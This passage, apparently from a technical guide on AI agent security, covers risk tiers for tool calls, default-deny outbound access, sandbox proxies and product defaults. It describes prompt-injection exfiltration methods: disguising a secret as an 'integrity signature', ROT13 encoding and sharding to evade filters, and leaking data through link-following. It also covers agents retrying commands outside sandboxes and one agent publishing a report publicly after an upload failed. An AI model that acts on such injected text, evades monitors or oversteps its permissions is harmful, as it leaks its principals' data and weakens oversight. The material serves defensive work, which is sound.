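The average is 3.3 for the deletion and 3.7 for the post, so the team would guard the post more closely than the deletion of its own orders. The deletion's low reach pulls its average down, but losing the orders is just as damaging if no outsider sees it happen. An average also gives a point of reach the same weight as a point of severity, which the team may have no reason to do. Taking the highest score avoids this problem, but both actions then score 5 and rank equally.

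*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) grades whole agents by their highest score. It rates each agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility, the systems the agent can reach, the scale of potential harm and the paths by which data can leave. A single 3 puts an agent in the High tier, even if its other eleven scores are 1s and its average is only 1.17.

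Liu and colleagues also calculate the average, which they say helps to separate Low from Medium. Under the rules as stated, it can't affect the result, because an agent is Low only if every score is 1, and a single 2 makes it Medium. Their method also puts too many agents in the High tier. Irreversible actions, access to third-party systems and external paths for data each score 3, so almost any agent that can email outsiders is High.

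*Recursive Governance* (2026) uses a weighted score instead:

$$R = 0.6\,(I \times A) + 0.4\,T$$

Here *I* is the agent's impact, up to 10, *A* is its autonomy, up to 5, and *T* is a score for its tools, capped at 20. An agent leaves the lowest tier when *R* reaches 15.2. Tools can add at most 0.4 × 20 = 8 points, so tools alone cannot move an agent out of that tier.

This works well for the paper's example, a read-only agent with 60 simple tools, an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1. The agent scores 9.2 and stays in the lowest tier. But no agent with those impact and autonomy scores could exceed 9.2, even if its tools could delete databases and publish files. The scheme therefore relies on whoever rates the agent's impact to account for what its tools can do.

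Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, avoids arithmetic by checking the properties in a fixed order. The scale runs from L0 to L6 and grades what an agent did after an attacker planted instructions in its data. The levels are:

- L0: the agent did nothing harmful.
- L1: the agent tried something harmful, but a safeguard blocked it.
- L2: the agent did something reversible that affected only its user.
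- L3: the agent did something irreversible that affected only its user.
- L4: the effect reached another party, an outside address or something shared.
- L5: the action expanded privileges, for example by giving someone access to a file.
- L6: the agent completed a chain of harmful actions that grew worse.

A session gets the level of its worst action, unless it contains a chain that qualifies as L6. The scale is easy to apply because most levels depend on yes-or-no questions, but it leaves out how much was at stake. If an attacker caused both of the team's example actions and the table belonged to the user alone, the deletion would be L3 and the post L4, the same order the average gives.

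A team can avoid some of these problems by writing conditions instead of calculating one score. For example, it could refuse any irreversible action with a severity of 4 or more, and ask before any other action with a reach of 4 or more. It would then refuse the deletion and ask about the post, and anyone reading the log could see which condition applied.

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a system that classifies actions by reversibility and impact. It first blocks any action covered by a deny rule, then runs any remaining action covered by an allow rule, and sends the rest to a person. They warn that coarse categories block safe actions along with dangerous ones, while very fine categories take a lot of work to maintain.

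### Grading each call

*Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a paper on agents that run on small language models, grades each tool call together with its arguments because the same tool can do very different things depending on them. A narrow search and a bulk export may use the same tool but belong in different tiers, and the same may be true of filtered and unfiltered deletions. Adding a private event to a calendar is a low-impact change, while rescheduling a meeting and notifying the invitees belongs one tier higher.

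Sometimes a call's arguments don't contain enough information to judge its reach. Owiredu-Ashley's program can judge an email's reach from its recipient, but some calendar calls identify an event only by a code, so the program looks at the event itself. The push that triggers a public deployment requires a similar check, because its arguments name a private branch and only the team's deployment settings show that the branch is deployed to a public website.

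Designers can also leave unclear cases to a second model. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Its developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the user must approve it, while scrolling never is, so it runs at once. Clicking a button is a "maybe", because the button might open a menu or buy a flight. For each such click, a language model decides whether the user must approve it.

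A call that nobody has graded should start in the highest tier, because approving a harmless call takes the user little time, while letting a harmful one run may do permanent damage. Waghmare and Sufi follow this rule by assigning unrecognised calls to R4 by default, although their software accepts hints from a trusted source in place of a registry label. A known tool keeps its usual class if its arguments are missing or match none of the rules.

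Under Waghmare and Sufi's suggested policy, the agent may make an R4 call only if a person authorises it. By default, their software prompts for approval of any call graded R2 to R4 and leaves R0 and R1 calls to the user's existing permissions.

The right tier for a call can also change during a session. Waghmare and Sufi's session guard, described earlier, raises outbound calls to R4 once the agent has read data, unless the destination is allowlisted.

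The guard doesn't check whether the data was private, so no one has to decide what counts as a secret. But a coding agent usually begins by reading files, so the stricter tier applies almost from the start. A more selective guard would have to identify which tools return sensitive data, and the protocol's four hints don't cover this. A proposal from GitHub and OpenAI to add hints about trust and sensitivity was still a draft in March 2026.

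### Grading the eight calls

The table below shows how the team with the failing build might grade the agent's eight possible calls if it has a version history of its files but no backup of the database, and if pushing the branch doesn't trigger a deployment. The team's repository is the only destination on the allowlist. The last two columns show each call's tier before and after the agent reads the configuration file that contains the database password.

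The rules for two calls to outside destinations become stricter after the agent reads the password. The page fetch needs approval. The team refuses the public comment because a person skimming a long error log could easily miss a password inside it. The push stays in the same tier because it goes to the team's own repository, which already contains the password.

Running the tests and downloading a package both need approval from the beginning. The test code can read the password from the disk even if the agent has never opened the file, and the package may run code as soon as the agent installs it. The team refuses the deletion, but could require approval instead if there were a confirmed backup.

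| Call | Severity if wrong | Can the team undo it? | External reach | Tier before | Tier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | Low | There is nothing to undo | None | Run | Run |
| Edit a file | Low | Yes, from the version history | None | Notify | Notify |
| Run the tests | High if the code is malicious | Depends on what the code does | Anywhere the code can connect | Ask | Ask |
| Download a package | High if the package is malicious | Only partly, because its code may already have run | The site that hosts the package, and anywhere its code can connect | Ask | Ask |
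| Fetch a documentation page | Low, or high if the address contains the password | No, once the request has left | The site's owner | Run | Ask |
| Push a branch | Low | Yes, unless a colleague has already used it | None outside the team | Notify | Notify |
| Post a public issue comment | Low, or high if it contains the password | No, once someone has read it | Anyone | Ask | Refuse |
| Delete a database table | High | No, because there is no backup | None directly | Refuse | Refuse |

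## Why deny outbound access by default instead of judging each request?

The team with the failing build could let its agent contact any site and have a person, a filter or a second model judge each request. Under default denial, a request to any site not on the allowlist would fail, whatever it contained. This blocks some harmless requests, so it needs a justification. The usual case for it rests on five premises:

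1. Nobody can recall data once it has reached an outsider.
2. Operators can't rely on an agent that reads untrusted text to judge its own requests.
3. Filters that inspect content fail when an attacker re-encodes the data or splits it up.
4. For many tasks an operator can list the acceptable destinations, but nobody can list all the harmful ones.
5. A false denial, which blocks a legitimate and harmless request, is visible and repairable, while a wrongful permission may be silent and final.

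### Fail-safe defaults

The principle of denying access by default is much older than AI agents. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder called it fail-safe defaults in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a paper on controlling access to information in shared computers, and credited E. Glaser with suggesting it in 1965. They wrote that a system should base access on "permission rather than exclusion", in a passage that Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles* for a computer security course.

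Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that the designers of a large system will give some objects too little thought, so denying access by default is safer. They also argued that this default makes mistakes easier to notice, because a faulty rule for granting access tends to refuse someone, who soon notices, while a faulty rule for excluding people tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

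They were writing about stored information, but their first reason applies even more strongly to outbound traffic, because no operator has considered more than a tiny fraction of the sites on the internet. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it may do there.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. An operator may have a good reason to leave an agent's network access open, but should be able to state that reason.

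### Nobody can recall a disclosure

Suppose the agent sends the team's database password to a stranger. The team can't take the password back, but if someone notices the leak, the team can replace it so that the old one no longer works. This limits the stranger's access to the time between the leak and the replacement. If the stranger copies the whole database in that time, changing the password won't recover the copy.

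If the agent sends medical records instead, the team can't replace them, because a patient can't get a new medical history. An employer or blackmailer could still use the records years later. The organisation can compensate patients, but that won't make the records private again.

Waghmare and Sufi would put both leaks in R4, but the first premise supports much stricter blocking for the records. An operator can also reduce the possible loss beforehand. Willison (2026) recommends that any credentials a coding agent can see belong to accounts outside the live service, with strict spending limits.

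Most outbound requests, such as a search for an error message, carry nothing of value, so it doesn't matter that nobody can take them back. Irreversibility justifies blocking an outbound route only when the agent has something worth protecting.

### The agent is a poor judge of its own requests

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) traces the second premise to the weakness that prompt injection exploits, which is that a language model can't reliably tell the user's instructions from an attacker's. An agent that has mistaken an attacker's instruction for part of its task may make the same mistake when it checks its own request.

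Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, tested this with a made-up secret and web pages containing hidden instructions. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, ignored pages that openly told it to send the secret to an outside address. It complied in every trial when one page called the secret an "integrity signature" that the agent had to attach to its summary. Removing the rule to keep the secret confidential made little difference. Rahman and Kim conclude that the model treated the leak as a routine step in the task, rather than overriding a rule it had understood to apply.

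Newer systems may be much harder to fool. Rahman and Kim's attacks all failed against the ChatGPT product, and Anthropic reports similar results for its latest models when a second model screens their actions. A separate judge can also be better than the agent at spotting malicious instructions. In Rahman and Kim's tests, a model prompted only to look for instructions to leak a secret flagged every malicious page. But Rahman and Kim had told it what to look for, and an attacker can design text to get past the judge.

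*Containing the Autonomous Operator* assumes the worst case, as David C advised, rather than estimating how often such attacks succeed. It supposes that the attacker controls the agent's tool calls and identifies which safeguards would still hold. A network block would, because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. The drawback of this assumption is that the operator restricts a well-behaved agent as tightly as one under attack.

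The second premise also applies when there is no attacker. One of Anthropic's agents failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead.

### Filters miss data in disguise

If the agent can't judge its own requests, the team could install a filter that searches them for the password and blocks any that would send it to an untrusted site. The simplest version looks only for the exact characters, so an attacker can defeat it by telling the agent to write the password backwards.

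Rahman and Kim built such a filter and then improved it to recognise reversed text and several common encodings. The improved version stopped all of these but never caught ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. A programmer can add ROT13 to the filter, but the attacker can then switch to another encoding the model can write.

An agent could split an eight-letter password across eight requests, with one letter in each address, and no single request would contain anything that looks like a password. *Silent Egress* (2026) calls this sharded exfiltration and reports that it gets past tools that inspect one request at a time. A filter that remembers earlier requests could reassemble some of the data, but it would have to guess how the attacker had divided the data and over what period they had sent it.

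These weaknesses matter less when nobody is trying to hide anything. An agent that carelessly pastes an error log containing a password into a public comment won't encode the password first, so a simple filter can catch it.

The third premise also supports any other safeguard that works without reading the content, not only default denial. Rahman and Kim tested one that splits the agent into a planner, which makes the tool calls but never sees the web page, and a reader, which summarises the page but never has the secret. Taint tracking, another such safeguard, marks private data when it enters the system and blocks anything derived from it, whatever form it takes. This requires software that can follow the data through the agent's work, which a customer of a closed product usually can't do.

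### Listing the good destinations

To fix the failing build, the agent needs the team's repository, the site that hosts the packages and perhaps the manuals for a few libraries. A developer could list these in a few minutes. Nobody could list every address to block, because an attacker can register a new one after the team finishes the list. An attacker can also choose an address that resembles a trusted one, a trick that fooled GPT-4o in many of Rahman and Kim's trials.

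The fourth premise fails for open-ended web research. Suppose a user asks an agent how small towns have paid for flood defences. The useful pages may be on council websites, in local newspapers or on an engineer's blog, and the agent's task is to find them. A short list of allowed sites would prevent it from doing so, and a list long enough to include those pages would probably also include sites where an attacker can post a page or read a log.

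Anthropic's web-fetch tool for Claude restricts outbound access without blocking it entirely. Willison explains that it opens only addresses that the user typed or a search returned, so the agent can't put private data in an address it makes up. At first, the tool also followed links on pages it had opened. Ayush Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter, and Claude spelled out the user's name by following the links in order. To prevent this, Anthropic stopped the tool from following such links, which also prevents ordinary browsing from page to page.

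An operator who can't accept that limit could leave the web open and keep private data away from the agent. It is unclear how often operators face this choice. Rahman and Kim say their agent, which takes only one step, can't show how many real tasks have a list of destinations short enough to write down.

### Which mistakes come to light?

A legitimate request blocked by a closed network is easier to notice than a leak through an open one, because the agent receives an error. Someone can read the error, add the site to the list of allowed sites and run the task again. A leak succeeds like any other request, and the agent's answer may also look normal. *Silent Egress* found that most successful attacks got past safety checks that examine only the agent's output.

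Denials can be hard to see too. An agent that can't reach one source may use a worse one, and the user gets a weaker answer without knowing why. Some denials also do irreversible harm, for example by delaying an urgent security update. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, relays a report that a screening model sometimes stopped an agent from shutting down a malicious program the agent had started. A fixed rule could make a similar mistake.

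Frequent interruptions also lead people to remove the safeguard. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users had used a mode that bypasses permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands. This is why Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection to be easy to use. The fifth premise therefore holds only if the agent reports each block and someone can quickly allow outbound access that the work needs.

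### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Default denial blocks every agent from reaching unlisted destinations, regardless of what the agent reads or what information it has. Willison and Meta have each proposed a narrower rule that restricts only agents with a dangerous combination of abilities.

In June 2025, Willison described a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send data out. An attacker can put an instruction in the untrusted content that tells the agent to read the private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. Willison writes that catching 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security, and he advises users to avoid the full combination rather than rely on filters, because an attacker will look for whatever a filter misses.

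Users can give an agent all three parts of the trifecta without noticing. An email tool that can read and send messages has all three, since anyone can write to the user's inbox. Willison considers the outbound connection the easiest part to remove without making the agent much less useful. Denying outbound access by default removes that part for every agent, although an operator could also break the trifecta by removing a different part.

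Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, builds on this idea. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three properties must have a person's approval or another reliable check. Property C is broader than the last part of Willison's trifecta because it also covers actions that send no data out, such as deleting a database table.

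Meta gives three examples of agents that satisfy the rule. The last column shows what would change if the operator also blocked every unlisted destination.

| Agent | Properties | How Meta limits the other property | Effect of closing unlisted destinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research assistant | A and C | The browser has no saved logins, and the agent gets little private information beyond the user's request | It could no longer visit sites that nobody had foreseen |
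| Internal coder | B and C | Software filters out material from untrusted authors | It could no longer contact a new outside service, even when working only from trusted material |
| Travel assistant | A and B | A person confirms each booking or payment, and the agent visits only addresses that trusted sources return | It could no longer open an unlisted hotel's site, even if a trusted search returned the address |

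An agent may also change its configuration during a session. In Meta's example, the agent starts with internet access and no private data, then loses the ability to communicate externally when it enters internal systems. The change must be one-way, because reopening the network would let the agent send out what it had just read. The team could have the agent consult the manuals first and open the configuration file only after its network access is cut off.

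Property C makes the rule stricter than it first appears, because editing a file changes state. Once the agent has read an outside manual and the private configuration file, it has properties A and B. On a literal reading, each edit would then need approval, even with the network closed. Willison's trifecta would allow the edits because they send nothing out.

Both rules deal mainly with attackers. They would let the internal coder keep an open connection as long as it reads only trusted material, even though it could still publish something by mistake. Meta says its rule isn't enough to prevent agent mistakes or excessive privileges.

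### When is blocking worth the cost?

Whether to block a request depends on how likely it is to leak protected data and how much harm each mistake would do. Let *p* be the chance that the request leaks protected data. Let *L* be the loss that would remain after any repair the team can make, such as changing a password. Let *c* be the harm from denying a harmless request, including the delay and the time someone spends reviewing it.

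Allowing the request has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Blocking it until someone reviews it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*, because the delay is wasted only if the request was harmless. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

$$pL > (1-p)c, \qquad\text{which is the same as}\qquad p > \frac{c}{L+c}.$$

Suppose a leak would cost $50,000 and a false denial $5. Denying a request then costs less on average than allowing it if the chance of a leak is above 5 / 50,005, or about 1 in 10,000. If exactly one of 10,000 requests leaks the data, allowing them all costs $50,000, and holding them all for review costs 9,999 × $5 = $49,995. The team should therefore hold every request, even though all but one are harmless.

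The threshold changes a great deal with the amounts, which are all invented here.

| What could leak | Loss from a leak | Cost of a false denial | Block if the chance of a leak is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search terms of little value | $50 | $5 | 1 in 11 |
| A database password | $50,000 | $5 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| The same password, when a block would halt an overnight job | $50,000 | $200 | About 1 in 250 |
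| Patients' medical records | $5,000,000 | $5 | About 1 in 1,000,000 |

The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every leak. If the reviewer catches only a share *r* of them, blocking prevents a loss of *r* × *L* instead of *L*. Human testers in a study for Anthropic refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, the threshold for the password rises from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,360. Holding requests is therefore less worthwhile when review is careless, which is a reason for the team to decide on the permitted destinations beforehand.

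An allowlist applies the same rule in advance. The team's private repository belongs on it because sending the team's own code there discloses nothing new. An unknown site stays off the list because the team has no good estimate of *p* for it.

Past traffic is a poor source for that estimate. Suppose the team's agent has made a million requests without a known leak. A standard statistical calculation would put *p* below about 3 in a million with 95% confidence, far under the threshold for the password. But the calculation assumes that future requests will resemble past ones, and an attacker can wait, look for a method that works, and use it repeatedly. The record may also be wrong, since any unnoticed leak is counted as a harmless request.

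In Rahman and Kim's results, GPT-4o never leaked the secret when the page stated the instruction plainly, so a test with only that version would put the risk near zero. But an attacker who tried one wording of the "integrity signature" had a 52% chance of success, rising to 82% with two wordings and 96% with three. For this reason, *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, criticises tests that use a fixed set of attacks and argues that researchers should test a defence against attackers who adapt to it.

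Suppose one request in 1,000 follows an attacker's instruction that has a 10% chance of causing a leak. Then *p* is 1 in 10,000, which is the threshold for the password. If the attacker finds wording that works 96% of the time, *p* rises to about 1 in 1,040, although nothing in the earlier traffic has changed.

### Harm to outsiders

Outbound access can also harm people outside the organisation. Even without any of its principal's secrets, an agent with an open connection can send spam, submit false forms or attack another company's website.

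Removing an agent's access to private data therefore weakens only part of the case for default denial. The first and third premises no longer matter much, because the agent has little to reveal and nothing to disguise. The other premises still apply, because untrusted text can mislead the agent, nobody can list every site it might harm, and the principal may not notice an attack on someone else.

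In the decision rule, *L* then becomes the loss to outsiders, and *p* becomes the chance that the request harms one of them. If that loss is $20,000 and a false denial still costs $5, the threshold is about 1 in 4,000. Because outsiders would bear most of the damage, an operator that counts only its own losses would set *L* near zero and leave the connection open.

Meta acknowledges that the Rule of Two doesn't deal with spam or with agents that make attackers more capable. Its web research assistant, for example, has no access to sensitive systems, but it can fill in forms and send many requests to any address. An operator could let such an agent read any page but require approval before it submits a form, and could limit how many requests it sends. These restrictions would still allow most research, but they wouldn't prevent every outside effect, because some sites take an action when a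 visitor merely opens an address.

### Open access with monitoring

The main alternative to default denial is to leave the network open and have software watch for harmful requests. Claude Code's auto mode is a well-developed version of this approach. It blocks calls that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. In August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several plans.

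Its supporters can point out that the people meant to review requests often don't. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In the study mentioned above, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, most of which the human testers had approved. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, adds that human review becomes a bottleneck when agents work for hours or in parallel. A looser safeguard may protect people better if they would switch off a stricter one.

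A monitor can also make distinctions that a list of destinations can't. If a code-hosting site is on the allowlist, the agent can push the team's code to a private repository there or to a stranger's public one. Auto mode checks whether the repository is public, private or trusted. Auto mode can also let a research agent visit sites that nobody thought to list.

If the monitor misses a share *m* of leaks, the expected cost of allowing a request in the decision rule becomes *p* × *m* × *L*. Auto mode missed 7% of the synthetic attacks in one set of tests. At that rate, the threshold for the $50,000 password rises from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 700, so the team could reasonably allow many more requests.

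Anthropic warns that 7% isn't the miss rate on real traffic. Like *p*, the share is also hard to estimate because attackers look for requests that the monitor misses. Within weeks of the change, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that usually worked. Willison had already questioned how any monitor would recognise a software package with an ordinary-looking name that uploads the user's files when it runs.

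Monitoring that detects a leak only afterwards is most useful for data that the team can replace. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the example of a military plan, which its owners may be able to replace if they know it has leaked. Even prompt discovery comes too late to make leaked medical records private again. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that computer systems rarely relied on detecting leaks afterwards because it was hard to guarantee that anyone would discover the breach.

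Anthropic doesn't leave every outbound action to case-by-case judgement either. It designed auto mode never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, so users who want to do that must leave the mode or run the command themselves. The second model can still refuse such an action only if it detects it. Willison agrees with Rehberger's advice to combine a sandbox, limits on outbound access and monitoring. The monitor can then check for misuse of the permitted sites, and the network can block a disguised request to any other site even if the monitor misses it.

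## How is default denial enforced, and which paths stay open?

Suppose the team with the failing build blocks every unlisted site, but its agent needs a library from PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. The download succeeds only if something on the network can recognise PyPI and let the request through. This is usually a proxy, a program that makes connections on behalf of other programs.

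### The path of a package download

Claude Code has an optional sandbox for the commands its agent runs, which Anthropic describes in documentation from October 2026. On a Linux machine, a download with pip, the usual installer for Python packages, would go as follows:

1. Pip starts inside the sandbox, where the operating system gives it no connection to the network. Settings that most download tools follow direct it to a proxy, which runs on the same machine but outside the sandbox.
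2. Pip asks the proxy for a connection to pypi.org.
3. The proxy looks for that name in its lists of allowed and denied domains.
4. If the name is allowed, the proxy resolves it, which means looking up the numerical address behind it. It refuses the connection if the name leads only to local addresses, such as the machine itself.
5. Otherwise, the proxy opens the connection and relays the traffic.

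If the name is on neither list, the outcome depends on the user's settings. The software may prompt the user, who can allow the site for one session or permanently. In auto mode, the second model may decide instead. A strict setting blocks the connection without a prompt. In the mode that bypasses permission checks, the proxy allows the connection unless a strict setting is on, so the network can be open while the sandbox is running.

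After a refusal, the agent sees the blocked host's name in the command's result. OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, also keeps a log for the operator. According to NVIDIA's *Which AI agent runtime blocks all outbound network connections by default* (March 2026), each entry gives the destination, the port, the program that made the attempt and the reason for the refusal. The team can use this log to find sites missing from its list of permitted sites, but a log of refusals won't show data that left through one of them.

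The proxy checks the address as well as the name because the owner of an allowed name chooses which address it points to. Without this check, an allowed name could lead the agent to an internal database or to the service that gives a cloud machine its credentials. Claude Code's proxy used to connect to whatever address an allowed name pointed to, until Anthropic added the check in a later version.

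Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar check, which *Agent approvals & security* describes as a best-effort measure that reduces the risk without removing it. To remove the risk, the software would have to connect only to the exact address it had checked.

### Keeping the check out of the agent's reach

An attacker who controls the agent's tool calls can change any rule the agent can change. The operator therefore has to protect the proxy, the route to it and the list it reads.

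Some programs ignore the settings that direct traffic to a proxy. On an ordinary machine they would connect directly, but inside the sandbox they can't connect because no other route exists. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* (November 2026) describes the same arrangement. When OpenShell uses the container program Docker, for example, it disables the sandbox's networking and leaves only a private channel to a supervisor that makes the decisions. In March, NVIDIA had described the proxy as running inside the sandbox. Running it outside is safer, because a program that took over the whole sandbox could tamper with a proxy inside it.

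The list also needs protection. Claude Code stops sandboxed commands from writing to its settings files, because a command that could edit them could grant itself permissions. A user who turns off the sandbox's file restrictions and keeps only the network ones loses this protection, and a command could then write a settings file that widens its own access the next time it runs.

An agent may also be able to leave the sandbox by asking. When a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, the agent can propose running it again outside, with no network restrictions. The user normally decides, but there are exceptions:

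- If the user has already written a rule allowing that command, the rule approves the second attempt too.
- In auto mode, the second model decides.
- In the mode that bypasses permission checks, the command runs without a prompt.

Claude Code also runs commands without a sandbox if a required component is missing. An organisation can change both behaviours for all its developers, so that the agent can't retry a command outside the sandbox and the program won't start if the sandbox is unavailable.

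In OpenShell, a request for an unlisted destination goes to an operator, whose approval lasts until someone destroys the sandbox. If the operator approves a documentation site at the start of the job, the agent can still reach it after reading the database password.

### How strict can an allowlist be?

The team can choose among several levels of strictness.

| Rule | Effect on the package download | What commands could still send out |
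|---|---|---|
| No network | Fails, so someone must install the package beforehand | Nothing directly |
| Listed domains | Works if PyPI is on the list | Anything that a listed site accepts |
| Listed domains, read-only methods | Works, because a download only fetches | Data in the address of a request to a listed site |
| Rules by program, method and path | Works only when the approved installer makes the request | Anything that fits the narrower rules |

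Lists of domains have largely replaced lists of numerical addresses. The web hosting company Vercel points out that a handful of addresses can serve thousands of domains, so a rule that permits one address may permit many unrelated sites. *Caging the Agents* by Maiti (2026), which describes security for nine agents at a healthcare technology company, reports that lists of addresses also need regular updates because the addresses change.

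A read-only rule limits how an agent may use a permitted site. Every web request has a method that specifies the kind of operation. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* (May 2026) describes a setting for the cloud version of Codex that permits only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the methods for fetching a page or asking about it. The setting blocks POST, which programs use to submit forms and upload files. With this setting on, the team's agent could download its package but couldn't push its branch.

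Checking the method is harder than checking the domain because encryption hides the method. The domain name normally appears unencrypted at the start of a secure connection, so Vercel's firewall can read it and reject an unlisted destination before any data goes out. To see the method or the path (the part of the address after the domain), a proxy has to decrypt the traffic. OpenShell's proxy does this with a certificate that programs in the sandbox trust, then encrypts the request again for the real site.

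Claude Code's built-in proxy doesn't decrypt traffic by default. It relies on the hostname the program supplies, and Anthropic warns that sandboxed code might exploit this to reach a host that isn't on the list. Users who need a stronger guarantee can replace the proxy with one that inspects the traffic.

OpenShell also has the narrowest rules. An example in NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* (April 2026) lets only pip and a similar installer, uv, reach PyPI's two domains. A script that tried to contact PyPI by other means would fail. To stop an agent from replacing pip with its own program of the same name, OpenShell records a digital fingerprint of each approved program when it first runs and refuses connections if the fingerprint later changes. A rule can cover programs that an approved program starts, so code that a package runs during installation might still have pip's access.

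A second example lets an agent read everything on GitHub and write freely to one repository, but only create or edit issues in another. It also allows POST requests to GitHub's GraphQL interface, where the request body determines what the request does, so a rule based on method and path can't distinguish a harmless query from a change. OpenShell has a separate type of rule that checks the GraphQL operation itself, and NVIDIA recommends it for services where such requests can be destructive.

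By default, OpenShell's proxy logs requests that break these finer method and path rules but still forwards them. NVIDIA suggests starting this way to check that the rules fit the agent's normal work. If the operator then forgets to turn on blocking, the log will show each forbidden upload, but the data will already have left.

### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

An allowlist can't stop an agent from sending a password to a permitted site, so it is safer if the agent never has the password. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, from Vercel, explains that every program in a sandbox can read a credential stored there, and malicious code can copy it for use long after the sandbox has stopped.

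Instead, the proxy can hold the credential and add it to outgoing requests. Suppose the agent needs an access token to download a private package. The agent's program sends its request without the token, or with a placeholder. The proxy confirms that the destination may receive the token, inserts the real value and forwards the request. If the agent publishes the placeholder by mistake, no one can use it.

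The proxy has to decrypt a request before it can insert a token, so Claude Code can do this only when the user turns on decryption, which is still experimental. The user can name the hosts that may receive each token. If the user names none, the proxy inserts the token into any request that contains the placeholder and goes to a domain on the allowlist, even if that domain doesn't need the token.

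An audit of Maiti's agents shows why operators might want this separation. It found 12 access keys in one agent's startup file, including keys for GitHub and for the service that runs its language model. Another agent's credentials file was readable by every program on the machine. Maiti moved the credentials to a separate proxy beside each agent, so an attacker who takes over an agent can use the proxy but can't read the keys. This limits theft more than misuse, because the attacker can still send harmful requests through the proxy while the attack lasts.

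The team could set Claude Code to keep sandboxed commands from seeing the password in the build's configuration file, and on Linux the tests would then read a placeholder. But the agent's file-reading tool runs outside the sandbox and could still open the original, unless the team also wrote a permission rule to block it. The tests might also fail, because most database programs don't use the proxy and so couldn't connect. It is simpler to follow Willison's advice and give the agent a password that doesn't work on the live database.

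### What do products ship as their default?

The makers of sandboxes disagree about whether the network should start open or closed. The table gives each maker's documented default.

| Product | Documentation as of | Default network access for commands |
|---|---|---|
| Codex on the user's machine | June 2026 | Off |
| Codex in OpenAI's cloud | June 2026 | On during setup, then off when the agent starts |
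| Claude Code sandbox | October 2026 | The sandbox is off; when a user turns it on, the list of allowed domains is empty |
| NVIDIA OpenShell | November 2026 | Denied, except for destinations in the policy |
| Vercel Sandbox | February 2026 | Unrestricted |

The cloud version of Codex installs the software it needs while online, and OpenAI removes any secrets before the agent begins work offline. On 3 June 2025, OpenAI added an option, off by default, to give the agent internet access (Willison, 2025, *Codex agent internet access*).

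On the user's own machine, network access is easy to misconfigure because it depends on two settings. One turns the network on, and the other restricts it to a list of domains. A user who changes only the first gives the agent's commands unrestricted access. If the user changes both but lists no domains, the commands can't reach any outside site.

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Without it there is no network list, and permission rules, prompts or the second model determine whether a command may connect. When a user turns the sandbox on, the list starts empty, but many users will allow PyPI the first time they are prompted.

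OpenShell denies unlisted traffic from the start, but an operator who supplies no policy gets a standard one that already allows some traffic. According to NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference* (March 2026), that policy included everything Claude Code needed but nothing for Codex, which couldn't contact OpenAI's model until the operator wrote a custom policy.

Vercel's sandboxes have unrestricted access to the public internet by default (*Sandbox firewall*, last updated 10 February 2026). Once an operator supplies an allowlist, the firewall rejects traffic to any destination not on it. E2B's rented sandboxes also had open internet access by default in August 2026. Docker's local sandboxes instead block outbound traffic unless a rule allows the destination (*Default security posture*, July 2026).

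An operator can't assume that a product called a sandbox restricts the network. Vercel's and E2B's sandboxes separate the agent's code from other machines, but by default they don't stop that code from uploading whatever it can read.

### Which paths remain?

Permitted sites are the widest path left. NVIDIA describes each allowed destination as a potential route for exfiltration, and Anthropic gives the same warning about broad domains such as github.com, where anyone can open an account and store files. Convenient lists often include such sites. OpenAI's preset for common software dependencies has about 70 domains, including github.com, gitlab.com and google.com. Some agents also need sites built to receive messages, and Maiti's list for one group of agents includes the chat services Slack and Telegram. Rules that limit HTTP methods and URL paths narrow these openings, but an agent that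 has to post messages must still be able to send text.

Name resolution is another path, because looking up a name sends a message out of the sandbox. A sandbox that blocks web traffic but lets programs look up any name is still partly open. Claude Code's proxy avoids this by checking a name against the list before looking it up, and Docker's sandboxes send all lookups through an internal service that applies the network rules.

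Redirects are a third path. A permitted site can send the program to a different address. If the program follows the redirect through the proxy, the proxy checks the new destination like any other. The risk is greater when a service outside the sandbox fetches pages for the agent, because that service may follow the redirect without checking the operator's list.

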